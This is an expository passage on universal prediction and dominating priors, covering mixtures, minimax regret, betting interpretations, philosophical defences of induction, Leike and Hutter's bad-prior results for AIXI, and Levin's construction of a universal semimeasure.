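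Equal positive weights are impossible for an infinite list because their sum would be infinite. One solution is to give the i-th member the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). This equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so when the weights are added, every term cancels except the initial 1. The bound on extra surprise, −log2 of the weight, is then 1 bit for the first member, about 19.9 bits for the 1,000th and about 39.9 bits for the millionth. With weights of 2^-i, the bound is again 1 bit for the first member, but it is 1,000 bits for the 1,000th.

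The mixture's surprise exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most log2(1/w) bits. No choice of weights keeps this bound small for every member, because at least one of the first N members has a weight of 1/N or less and therefore a bound of log2 N bits or more. Weights of 1/(i(i + 1)) give bounds within about a factor of two of this minimum for large i. The bound is finite for each member, but in an infinite class it has no upper limit across members, and the mixture may take a long time to predict as well as a member far down the list.

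The weights can matter even more for sequences outside the class. In an example of Ryabko's, the k-th member is certain that the sequence consists of k 0s followed by 1s forever, and the actual sequence consists only of 0s. After n 0s, the members that have not yet failed are those from the n-th onwards. Under weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) they began with a total weight of 1/n, so the mixture's surprise is log2 n, or about 10 bits after a thousand 0s. Under weights of 2^-k the surprise is n − 1 bits, or 999, hardly better than a fair coin's. (Ryabko uses weights proportional to 1/k², which behave in the same way.)

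Any countable class has a mixture that dominates every member. The class of all computable measures is countable, so it has one. The universal semimeasure M is also such a mixture, over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

### Every dominating measure is a mixture

Averaging is not just one way to achieve dominance. As the idea of a grain of truth already implied, any measure ν that dominates μ with a constant c < 1 is itself a mixture:

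ν = c·μ + (1 − c)·ρ

Here ρ is what remains of ν after subtracting c·μ, divided by 1 − c. Dominance keeps it from being negative, and it is additive, meaning that its values for x0 and x1 add up to its value for x, because ν and μ are. To dominate a hypothesis is therefore the same as to give it positive weight, even if the forecaster never thought of ν as a mixture. Take the forecaster who gives a 1 probabilities of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and who dominates the measure that is certain of 1s with constant 1/2. This forecaster gives a run of n 1s the probability (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). With c = 1/2, the remainder ρ gives the run a probability of

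2·(n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) − 1 = 1/(n + 1)

This is the probability under Laplace's rule. As long as only 1s appear, the forecaster is an even mixture of Laplace's rule and complete certainty.

The fair coin doesn't dominate the 75% coin, so we can't write the fair coin as a mixture that gives the 75% coin any weight.

The argument extends to a countable class, meaning one whose members fit on a list. Suppose ν dominates each μ_i with constant c_i. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, we can split ν(x) into those fractions and apply dominance to each piece:

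ν(x) = ν(x)/2 + ν(x)/4 + … ≥ (c1/2)·μ1(x) + (c2/4)·μ2(x) + …

Subtracting the right side from ν leaves something nonnegative and additive. If anything remains, dividing it by its total gives a measure, as before. So ν is a mixture in which every μ_i has positive weight. (For a finite list, equal fractions do the same job.)

The fractions are there because the full constants c_i may add up to more than 1, in which case they can't all be weights in one mixture ν. For example, the fair coin dominates itself with constant 1. It also dominates, with constant 2/3, the measure under which the first bit is 1 with probability 1/4 and the later bits are fair. These constants add up to 5/3, which is possible because similar measures can put much of their probability on the same outcomes.

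### Why no measure dominates every coin

The biases between 0 and 1 are uncountable: no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. For coins this rules out dominance altogether.

Let T_p be the event that the long-run fraction of heads is exactly p. By the law of large numbers, a coin of bias p gives T_p probability 1 and every other coin gives it probability 0, so the measures for any two different biases are mutually singular. If ν dominates the coin of bias p with constant c, then ν gives T_p probability at least c, because dominance on strings extends to all events. But the events T_p do not overlap, so at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more under ν, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. We can therefore list every bias whose T_p has positive probability under ν. This list is countable, so it omits nearly all the biases between 0 and 1, and ν cannot dominate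 the coins with those biases.

An uncountable class can have a dominating measure if its members overlap enough. For example, the fair coin dominates, with constant 1/2, every measure under which the first toss lands heads with some probability p and every later toss is fair. There is one such measure for each p, so the class is uncountable. Ryabko gives an exact criterion for the weaker relation of absolute continuity. It uses the distance between two measures, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. All the members of a class are absolutely continuous with respect to some one measure exactly when a countable part of the class comes arbitrarily close to every member, and any mixture of that countable part is then such a measure. Any two coins with different biases are at distance 1, the maximum, so the class of coins fails this test as well.

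A mixture over all the rational biases dominates every coin of rational bias. For a coin of irrational bias, such as 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071, the mixture includes fractions close to the true bias. Predicting that coin's tosses with a bias of 0.7 adds only about 0.00017 bits of surprise per toss on average, or one bit every 5,700 tosses. Closer fractions add less per toss but may have smaller weights in the mixture. The mixture's expected excess surprise per toss therefore tends to zero as the number of tosses grows, although the total has no fixed bound.

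### Halving the cost of an unknown bias

Laplace's rule spreads its weight evenly over all biases, using an integral instead of the sum, so no single bias has positive weight. If every toss lands heads, its total surprise exceeds that of a forecaster certain of heads by 10 bits after 1,023 tosses and by 20 bits after 1,048,575.

A coarser choice of biases does better. A sender can transmit the number of heads, then encode the tosses with the coin whose bias equals the observed frequency. There are n + 1 possible counts, so if each gets an equally long codeword, the message is exactly log2(n + 1) bits longer than it would be using the best coin alone. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) cites this calculation and adds that a better-chosen grid of biases reduces the excess to about (1/2)·log2 n bits plus a constant.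 Grünwald explains that neighbouring biases need be no closer than about 1/√n, because n tosses are too few to tell closer coins apart. That leaves roughly √n coins, and naming one takes (1/2)·log2 n bits.

A small change to Laplace's rule achieves the same growth without a grid. After n tosses with k heads, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives the next head a probability of

(k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

On a run of heads, its forecasts are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on, which rise faster than Laplace's 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes the rule as a mixture over all biases θ with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which is about five times as high at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 1/2. The extra weight near 0 and 1 helps on sequences that are nearly all heads or all tails, where Laplace's rule does worst. By the worst-case formula in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*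 (2008), the excess over the best coin is at most about 5.8 bits at n = 1,023, compared with 10 bits for Laplace's rule.

### The smallest possible worst case

In 1987, Yuri Shtarkov proved a theorem that gives the exact minimax regret for a fixed number of tosses, n. This is the smallest worst-case excess surprise that a forecaster can guarantee relative to the member of the class that did best in hindsight. For each string x of length n, let m(x) be the highest probability that any member of the class gives it, and let S be the sum of m(x) over all such strings.

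The numbers m(x)/S add up to 1 and a forecaster's probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one string gets a probability of m(x)/S or less. On that string the excess is at least log2 S. The normalized maximum likelihood distribution gives every string exactly m(x)/S, so its excess is exactly log2 S on all of them, and every other forecaster has a larger worst-case excess. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) gives a proof along these lines. The same result was already known for forecasters who receive side information before each prediction, provided that they know all of it in advance. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) reviews that case and introduces a new measure of a class's complexity for the general case.

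For two tosses and the class of all coins, the best coin for each sequence gives it probability 1 if it is HH or TT, and 1/4 if it is HT or TH. These four probabilities add up to S = 2.5, so the minimax regret is log2 2.5, or 1.32 bits. The optimal probabilities are 0.4 each for HH and TT, and 0.1 each for HT and TH.

| Tosses | Laplace's rule: largest excess (bits) | Krichevsky–Trofimov rule: largest excess (bits) | Minimax regret (bits) |
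|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,023 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,048,575 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 10.3 |

For long sequences the minimax regret approaches (1/2)·log2(πn/2), a special case of a formula in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022). The worst-case regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule stays about half a bit higher because of sequences whose frequency of heads is close to 0 or 1. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024), mixtures that put even more weight near 0 and 1 remove this gap in the limit.

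In a finite class of M members, m(x) is at most the sum of the members' probabilities for x, so S is at most M and the minimax regret is at most log2 M. It can be much lower for short sequences, when the members are hard to tell apart. With the fair coin and the 75% coin, the minimax regret is 0.32 bits for one toss and 0.68 bits for ten, and it approaches 1 bit as the number of tosses grows. The even mixture has a larger excess of 0.975 bits after ten heads, but it doesn't require the number of tosses to be fixed in advance.

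The minimax forecaster has to know the sequence's length in advance. In the two-toss game, it gives HH a probability of 0.4. In the three-toss game, it gives HHH and HHT a combined probability of 31/78, or about 0.397. Both figures are probabilities of starting with two heads, but they differ, so the two assignments do not belong to a single measure on strings of increasing length.

The two standards can even lead to opposite choices of forecaster. Ryabko considers the class of all sequences that contain only 0s from some point on, each paired with a forecaster that assigns it probability 1. Every string of length n begins some such sequence, so m(x) = 1 for all 2^n strings. The minimax regret is n bits, and the fair coin achieves it at every length. But on each of these sequences, the fair coin falls another bit behind the right forecaster in every round. The class is countable, so there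 is a mixture that falls behind each forecaster by only a fixed number of bits. Ryabko concludes that "being minimax optimal for each n separately may be useless".

### Dominance with decreasing coefficients

Ryabko and Hutter's weaker form of dominance, in which the constant c_n may shrink with the length n, covers all these cases. A mixture of a countable class has a fixed constant for each member. Laplace's rule has the constant 1/(n + 1) against every coin, and no larger constant works for that rule, because a run of heads attains it. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a c_n close to 1/√(πn), which shrinks only about as fast as the square root of Laplace's constant.

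Counting rules also work for sources with memory, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last k bits. *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* describes sorting the bits by the k bits before them and running a separate counting rule for each of the 2^k possible contexts. With k = 1, one copy of Laplace's rule predicts what follows a 0 and another predicts what follows a 1. If the first bit is treated as a fair toss, this pair of rules has a total surprise of 12.3 bits on the first hundred bits of 010101…, compared with 100 bits under a fair coin.

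Each context adds at most log2(n + 1) bits of excess, so the total excess is at most 2^k·log2(n + 1) bits, apart from the first k bits. Ryabko and Hutter express this as dominance with coefficients that shrink like a power of n. The predictor doesn't need to know k in advance, because using a mixture over k = 0, 1, 2, … adds, for each k, only a fixed number of bits that doesn't grow with n.

They also prove that if c_n shrinks like a power of n and μ generates the data, then with probability 1 the gap between the forecasts, averaged over the rounds so far, tends to zero. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over possible sequences. They leave open whether the result holds whenever log(1/c_n) grows more slowly than n, and whether good prediction requires some form of shrinking dominance at all.

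Even for an uncountable class, some mixture of countably many members is close to the best choice. Ryabko proves that for any class and any forecaster, some such mixture has an expected surprise over n symbols that exceeds the forecaster's by at most 8·log2 n bits plus a much smaller term, whichever member of the class generates the data. No fixed number of bits can replace the logarithm. For the class of sequences that are all 0s from some point on, every mixture does worse than the fair coin on some member at some lengths, by a margin that grows without limit.

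The theorem requires the data source to belong to the class. For the case where the source may lie outside the class and the aim is only to predict about as well as the best member, Ryabko constructs classes for which some forecaster succeeds but every mixture of members falls behind by an amount proportional to the sequence length.

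## Why a prior should dominate the alternatives

The usual reason to want a prior that dominates many rivals is that the bound on its excess surprise over each rival holds on every sequence, so a forecaster can rely on it without knowing what produces the data. The rules of probability alone don't require such a prior. A forecaster who treats every sequence as fair coin tosses breaks none of them, yet still gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2 after a million 1s in a row.

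### Reliable forecasters and optimal ones

Sterkenburg distinguishes reliable forecasters from optimal ones. A forecaster is reliable for a class of measures if, whenever a member μ generates the data, its forecasts converge to μ's with probability 1. It is optimal for the class if its total surprise on every sequence exceeds each member's by at most a fixed number of bits. A mixture of a countable class has both properties, but only reliability assumes that a member of the class generates the data.

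Reliability helps only if some member of the class generates the data. For the class of all computable measures, this requires the part of nature we observe to be computable. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that he knew of no computability restrictions on nature like those on statisticians. Optimality helps if the class contains the forecasters we would otherwise use, and these are plausibly computable even if nature is not. According to the forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a person who predicts by a computable method cannot beat Solomonoff's predictor by more than a constant in total log score, even if the universe is uncomputable and favors that person's predictions.

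An optimal forecaster can still predict badly if every member of the class does. A mixture of two coins, for example, never learns the pattern 010101….

Optimality also does not mean that the forecasts converge to the right answer whenever some member's forecasts do. Sterkenburg points out that this would be too much to ask. The earlier mixture of Laplace's rule with an erratic forecaster shows why. On an endless run of 1s, Laplace's forecasts converge to 1, but the mixture's forecasts still drop close to 0 in certain rounds, however long the run.

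### Reichenbach's wager

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach similarly defends induction without claiming that it is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had argued that nobody can show that observed patterns will continue, because logic alone does not establish it and an appeal to induction's past success assumes the conclusion. Reichenbach accepted this, but denied that a justification must show that induction will succeed. He imagined a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but has reason enough to operate because he knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation".

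For Reichenbach, the aim of induction is to find an event's long-run frequency. His method, the straight rule, takes the frequency seen so far as the estimate. The straight rule will find the long-run frequency if the observed frequency settles down to a limit, which is the only case in which any method can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out several objections to the argument. Infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit, such as one that adds 10/n to the observed frequency after n observations, and the argument doesn't constrain what a rule does in the short run. A sequence can also be predictable without having a limiting frequency, as Sterkenburg stresses in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. An example is the sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share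 of 1s keeps oscillating between about 1/3 and 2/3, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every bit.

Reichenbach considered a clairvoyant who foresees everything, and replied that we would need induction to check the clairvoyant's record. But that check applies induction to methods, and it does not make the straight rule any better at predicting the events themselves.

A dominating mixture avoids much of this trouble. We judge it by comparing its total surprise with that of other forecasters instead of by a limiting frequency, and the bound on its extra surprise holds for short sequences as well as in the long run. If the mixture gives the clairvoyant a weight of 1/1000, its total surprise is at most 10 bits on any sequence that the clairvoyant predicts perfectly.

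The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has based a defence of induction on results of this kind. He argues that pooling methods according to their track records is optimal, and that scientific methods have the best record so far. Sterkenburg finds that the argument achieves a lot but at best justifies following science for now, because the pool would shift its weight to astrology if astrology began to predict better.

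Reichenbach also compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, since a fisherman who does not try is certain to catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this assumes the fisherman loses nothing by trying. With a mixture, one can calculate the possible loss. A forecaster who would otherwise have used the fair coin can give it half the weight and divide the rest among forecasters that look for patterns. On every sequence, the mixture's total surprise is at most 1 bit more than the fair coin's. If Laplace's rule has a weight of 1/4 and a thousand 1s arrive, the mixture's total surprise is at most 12 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair coin alone.

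### Betting at a forecaster's prices

A forecaster's probabilities can also serve as prices. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) adopts the statistician Glenn Shafer's principle that claiming an outcome has distribution P amounts to offering to sell any payoff for its expected value under P. If a bookmaker sets prices using ν, then after the bits x, a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is b costs ν(b | x) dollars.

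A bettor who believes μ starts with $1 and spends the whole stake in every round, putting a fraction μ(b | x) of it on each possible bit b. When b occurs, the bettor holds μ(b | x)/ν(b | x) winning tickets for every dollar staked, so the stake grows or shrinks by that factor. By the chain rule, these factors multiply to

stake after x = μ(x) / ν(x)

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets according to μ at fair odds set by ν. The base-2 logarithm of the bettor's money, in dollars, is then the excess surprise of ν over μ in bits. If ν dominates μ with constant c, the bettor can never have more than 1/c dollars. For example, if the excess surprise is at most 3 bits, the bettor can never have more than $8.

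A bettor who believes in the 75% coin and bets at the fair coin's prices multiplies the stake by 1.5 on each head and halves it on each tail. Ten heads turn $1 into $57.67. If heads come up 75% of the time, the stake typically doubles about every five tosses, without limit. At the prices of the even mixture of the two coins, ten heads turn $1 into only $1.97, and no sequence can bring the stake above $2. If ν does not dominate μ, then for a bettor who believes μ and bets at ν's prices, some string of bits will bring the stake above any given sum.

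This covers every bettor who pays fair prices and never goes into debt, because each is betting by some probability distribution Q, whether or not they have one in mind. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that if a payoff S is never negative and costs $1 at the prices P, then Q = S·P is a probability distribution, and S equals Q/P.

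This argument is weaker than the Dutch book argument, which concerns prices so inconsistent that the bookmaker loses money whatever happens. The fair coin's prices are consistent, and the bettor may well lose. Under ν, the expected value of the stake is always $1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it has reached $1,000 after a given number of rounds is at most 1/1000. A bettor who reaches $1,000 has either been very lucky or produced strong evidence against ν. If the prior dominates the class, the evidence against it in favor of any rival in the class never exceeds a factor of 1/c.

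Dominance is just as useful to a bettor. Whatever prices P a bookmaker sets, a bettor who starts with 1 and bets according to ν holds ν(x)/P(x) after the outcomes x. This is at least c times the μ(x)/P(x) that the bettor would hold by using μ. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) applies this to the universal semimeasure. If P is computable, betting according to the universal semimeasure does as well, up to a constant factor, as any strategy whose winnings a program can approximate from below.

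### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. It matters because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

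A prior needs to follow Cromwell's rule for hypotheses as well as for finite strings. The fair coin gives every finite string a positive probability, which ensures only that the forecaster can always make a next forecast. It gives the hypothesis "every bit is 1" probability 0, even after a million 1s. Laplace's rule raises the probability of another 1 as such a run continues, but it also gives this hypothesis probability 0. After a thousand 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of 99.9%, another thousand 1s a probability of 50%, and 1s forever a probability of 0.

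If the rule covers hypotheses as well as strings, it requires a forecaster's measure to dominate each hypothesis, because dominating a measure is the same as giving it positive weight in a mixture. Suppose a forecaster gives "every bit is 1" a weight of 1/1000 and the fair coin the rest. The weight of "every bit is 1" passes one half after ten 1s and 99.9% after twenty. No forecaster can follow the rule for every hypothesis, though, because no measure dominates even all the coins of fixed bias.

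### The choice of a class

A forecaster must therefore decide which rivals to dominate, and critics argue that this decision is itself the kind of assumption about the world that optimality was supposed to avoid. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Colin Howson treats a prior as expressing inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can ultimately justify. Machine-learning researchers reach a similar conclusion from "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method succeeds in some possible circumstances only by failing in others.

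A simple version of such a theorem holds for surprise. If all strings of length n are equally likely, the fair coin has a lower expected surprise than any other forecaster, by the information inequality. A mixture that beats the coin on patterned strings must therefore lose to it on others, and its total losses over all strings exceed its total gains. This is consistent with the dominance bound, which limits how far a forecaster falls behind certain rivals, however badly those rivals predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats guarantees relative to a chosen model as partial justifications, which are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because they depend on a model.

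A defender of optimality can answer Howson that the class need only contain the available methods, not the truth, but the available methods change. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz's defence of induction needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods.

A forecaster can prepare for a newcomer by reserving some weight for it, say 1/1000, and assuming until it arrives that its predictions match the mixture's. The reserved weight then stays at 1/1000, and from the newcomer's first forecast onwards the mixture falls at most 10 bits behind it. However, all future newcomers must share a total weight of at most 1, so the bounds for late arrivals grow without limit. Starting with every computable forecaster would leave no computable newcomers to admit, but by an argument of Hilary Putnam's, no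 program could then compute the mixture's predictions.

### When the guarantee is worth having

Good long-run prediction does not require dominance. Sterkenburg derives reliability from a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that assumes only absolute continuity. For example, the fair coin does not dominate the earlier first-1 measure, but their forecasts are identical from the first 1 onwards. Absolute continuity is not necessary either. Laplace's rule does not dominate any coin, but by the law of large numbers its forecasts converge to the bias of whichever coin generates the tosses.

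These forecasters have no bound on excess surprise that is fixed before any data arrive and holds on every sequence. Someone who cares only about eventual accuracy on typical data does not need one. The case for dominance is strongest when the source of the data is unknown or hostile, or when early losses matter as much as late ones.

Even then, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. If a rival has a weight of 2^-1,000,000 in a mixture, the ceiling is a million bits. The fair coin meets the same ceiling for the first million bits, because its total surprise after n bits is exactly n and the rival's is at least 0. The mixture may do better than this worst case if another member with a larger weight predicts nearly as well as the rival. For a coin of irrational bias, such members are coins whose biases are nearby fractions. But the dominance inequality doesn't guarantee that the class contains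 such a member.

### Why logarithmic loss is special

The constant bound also depends on scoring forecasts by log loss. Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked whether an agent that acts on a universal mixture would do nearly as well as any computable agent on every sequence under other losses. Tor Lattimore replied with a counterexample that uses the simplest loss, one point for each wrong guess.

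Suppose a deterministic predictor guesses each bit of a sequence, and the actual bit is always the opposite of its guess. After T rounds the predictor has made T errors. A predictor that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1 have made T errors between them, so one of them has made at most T/2.

Choosing the guesses with a dominating prior does not help. Suppose that ν dominates the fair coin with constant 1/8 and that the predictor always guesses the bit ν makes more likely. Every guess is wrong on Lattimore's sequence, so each bit that occurs has probability at most 1/2 under ν, and ν's surprise after 1,000 rounds is at least 1,000 bits. By dominance, it is at most 1,003 bits. Nearly all the forecasts are therefore close to 1/2, and as probabilities they are hardly worse than the fair coin's. But the guesses based on them produce 1,000 errors, while one of the constant predictors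 makes at most 500.

A predictor can avoid this problem by guessing at random, provided that the sequence does not depend on the random draws. If it names 1 with probability p, its chance of error in a round is the distance between p and the actual bit, called the absolute loss. This loss is bounded. It is also convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the individual losses. Sterkenburg reviews ways of weighting K forecasters by past performance that work for all bounded convex losses. One of them keeps the total loss after n rounds within √(Kn) of the best forecaster's, which is about 141 for two forecasters and 10,000 rounds. Other weights replace K in this bound with a multiple of its logarithm, but no method can keep the gap from growing like √n for every bounded convex loss.

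Fair coin tosses show where the growth comes from. Under absolute loss, every forecaster has an expected loss of 1/2 per toss, or n/2 over n tosses. The better of "always heads" and "always tails" loses less than n/2, by the difference between the number of heads and n/2. The size of that difference averages about 40 for 10,000 tosses and 400 for a million. Every forecaster must therefore lose at least about 40 more than the better of these two on some sequence of 10,000 tosses.

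Luck of this kind helps far less under logarithmic loss. Predicting heads with certainty every time gives infinite surprise as soon as a tail appears. More generally, if ν generates the data, the betting argument implies that after a given number of rounds, another predictor's total surprise is k or more bits lower than ν's with probability at most 2^-k.

The algebra also works out unusually well. A forecaster's total logarithmic loss L corresponds to the probability e^-L when one measures the loss with natural logarithms. Averaging these probabilities gives another probability assignment, which a forecaster can actually use. For other losses one can write down the analogous quantity, with a positive number η that sets how strongly past losses affect the weights:

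−(1/η)·ln( w1·e^(−η·L1) + w2·e^(−η·L2) + … )

This quantity never exceeds L_i + (1/η)·ln(1/w_i), because the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. But the bound is useful only if some forecasting method keeps its total loss at or below this quantity on every sequence. A loss is called mixable if such a method exists for some η. Absolute loss is not mixable, but squared error is, so squared error also allows a bound that does not grow with the number of rounds, although the forecaster must combine the members by a different rule.

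### Agents whose actions change the data

Every guarantee so far compares forecasters on the same sequence. But an agent that acts on its forecasts also influences what it observes, and it never learns what would have happened had it acted differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly such an agent can do even with a dominating prior.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It predicts the consequences of its actions with a mixture ξ over a large class of environments, including all the computable ones, and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward, with less weight on the distant future. For any fixed series of actions, ξ dominates every environment in the class.

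Now choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule that picks an action after every history, and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter form the new mixture

ξ′ = (1/2)·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

This dominates ξ with constant ε/2, so it also dominates everything that ξ dominates. With ε = 0.01, its surprise exceeds that of ξ by at most 7.6 bits.

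As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights never change. The part in which departing from π is punished keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the weight, or 99%. The agent therefore expects a value of less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it departs from π. If following π has a value above 0.01 under ξ, the agent follows π and never learns that departing would not be punished. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

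In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. Its forecasts of observations and rewards while following π are still exactly as good as ξ's, and only its forecasts about actions it never takes are worse. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because predictions of low rewards later don't affect its choices.

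Another construction removes any reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps. The new mixture uses m random bits to decide whether to flip each of these m actions before passing it to the environment. The agent's choices then don't affect what it expects, so every policy looks equally good. This mixture dominates the original with constant 2^-m. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action at all.

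A policy is Pareto optimal relative to the class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard with any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. To improve on a policy π, a rival must choose a different action after some history. The class contains an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so π is Pareto optimal.

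Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that tries too few actions never collects the data that would correct its prior. Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a time as if it were the true one. Another method, BayesExp, brings the agent's expected reward close to the best attainable from its current position, on average over time, whatever universal prior it starts with. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best policy earns almost nothing.

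## How a universal semimeasure is built

The computable measures are countable, so some mixture of them dominates every one. But a program would need a list of these measures to calculate the mixture, and no program can produce that list.

### Why no program can list the computable measures

One can easily list all programs by going through all finite texts in order of length. But most of them don't compute a measure, and some give good answers for a long time before getting stuck on one input. To list only the programs that compute measures, one would have to establish that each gives an answer for every string and every margin of error. Running a program can't establish this, because a program that has run for a billion steps without answering may answer on the next. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can determine which programs compute measures.

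To explain the difficulty, Sterkenburg uses a simpler class, the functions that a program can compute for every whole number. Suppose a program could list them all as f1, f2, f3 and so on. A program could then also compute g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 for every n, so g would be on the list. But g differs from each f_n at n, so it can't be on the list, and therefore no program can list all these functions. A similar argument shows that no program can list the computable measures.

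The contradiction disappears if the functions may lack a value for some numbers. If g is entry number n, the equation g(n) = g(n) + 1 shows only that g has no value at n. This larger class contains every function that a program computes, including programs that get stuck on some inputs, and a program can list the whole class. Semimeasures allow a similar gap in probabilities, so a program that gets stuck still describes a usable assignment, which leaves part of the probability unassigned.

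### Approximating from below

A function f is lower semicomputable if some program, given x and a stage number t, returns a rational number f_t(x) that never decreases as t grows and converges to f(x). Some papers call such functions enumerable.

For example, number all programs and let h be the sum of 2^-i over every i for which program i eventually halts. To approximate h, start at 0 and run the programs in parallel: one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of the first three, and so on. Whenever program i halts, add 2^-i. The estimates rise to h, but no one can tell at any stage how far below h the current estimate is. If program 1 is still running after a year, it may halt the next day and add 1/2, or it may run forever and add nothing.

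Loosening computability to lower semicomputability adds new members to the class only if the probabilities may also add up to less than 1. Hutter points out that a true measure that is lower semicomputable is also computable. Suppose a program that estimates the probabilities from below has reached 0.62 for the string 0 and 0.37 for the string 1. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the first cannot exceed 0.63 and the second cannot exceed 0.38. Running the program longer narrows both margins as far as one likes.

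An infinite list of semimeasures can be weighted by 2^-K(i), where K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs i on a fixed universal machine. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the weights add up to at most 1. Numbers with short descriptions get larger weights, even if the numbers themselves are very large. Under the earlier weights of 1/(i(i + 1)), entry number 2^1,000,000 has a ceiling of two million bits. Under 2^-K(i), its ceiling is only the length of a short program that writes a 1 followed by a million 0s in binary.

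No program can compute K, because a shorter program that is still running may yet output i. But one can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest that has output i so far. These estimates of K(i) can only fall, so the estimates of 2^-K(i) can only rise, and the weights are lower semicomputable too.

### Levin's construction

Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970) presented a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Levin obtained it by mixing all the semimeasures in this class.

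The construction first turns every program into a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Take program i and treat its outputs as estimates of the probabilities of strings, ignoring any estimate lower than an earlier one for the same string. Keep a table of accepted values v(x), which all start at 0. Run the program on all strings and stages in parallel, so that getting stuck on one input doesn't block the others. Whenever an estimate for x exceeds v(x), raise v(x) towards it, but by no more than the string one bit shorter has left over. If that shorter string is y, the amount left over is

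v(y) − v(y0) − v(y1)

The value of the empty string may rise to at most 1.

Suppose a program's first estimates are 0.5 for the empty string, 0.4 for 0 and 0.3 for 1. The table records 0.5 and 0.4, but the value for 1 can rise only to 0.1. If the estimate for the empty string later rises to 1, the table records that too, and the value for the string 1 can then rise to the full 0.3. If the program then raises its estimate for the string 1 to 0.9, the value in the table stops at 0.6, because the other 0.4 is already assigned to the string 0.

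Whatever the program does, its table satisfies the semimeasure inequality at every stage. If the estimates converge from below to a semimeasure ν, the cap does not change the limit. The value of the empty string converges to ν(∅), since ν(∅) is at most 1. Suppose v(y) converges to ν(y). The value for y1 never exceeds ν(y1), so the room for y0 eventually exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to ν(y) − ν(y1), which is at least ν(y0) by the semimeasure inequality. So v(y0) converges to ν(y0). The same reasoning applies to y1 and then to longer strings. This way of capping each increase comes from a proof in Sterkenburg's *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, which uses it to build a machine instead of a table.

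The resulting list ν1, ν2, … contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure and nothing else. It has repetitions, because different programs can approximate the same function, but they do no harm. The second step is to mix the entries:

ξ(x) = 2^-K(1)·ν1(x) + 2^-K(2)·ν2(x) + …

Since the weights add up to at most 1 and every entry satisfies the semimeasure inequality, ξ is a semimeasure. To approximate it at stage t, add up the first t terms, using the current estimates of their weights and values. Later stages include more terms, and no weight or value ever falls, so the total only rises and ξ is lower semicomputable. Like any mixture, ξ dominates each of its entries, with the entry's weight as the constant:

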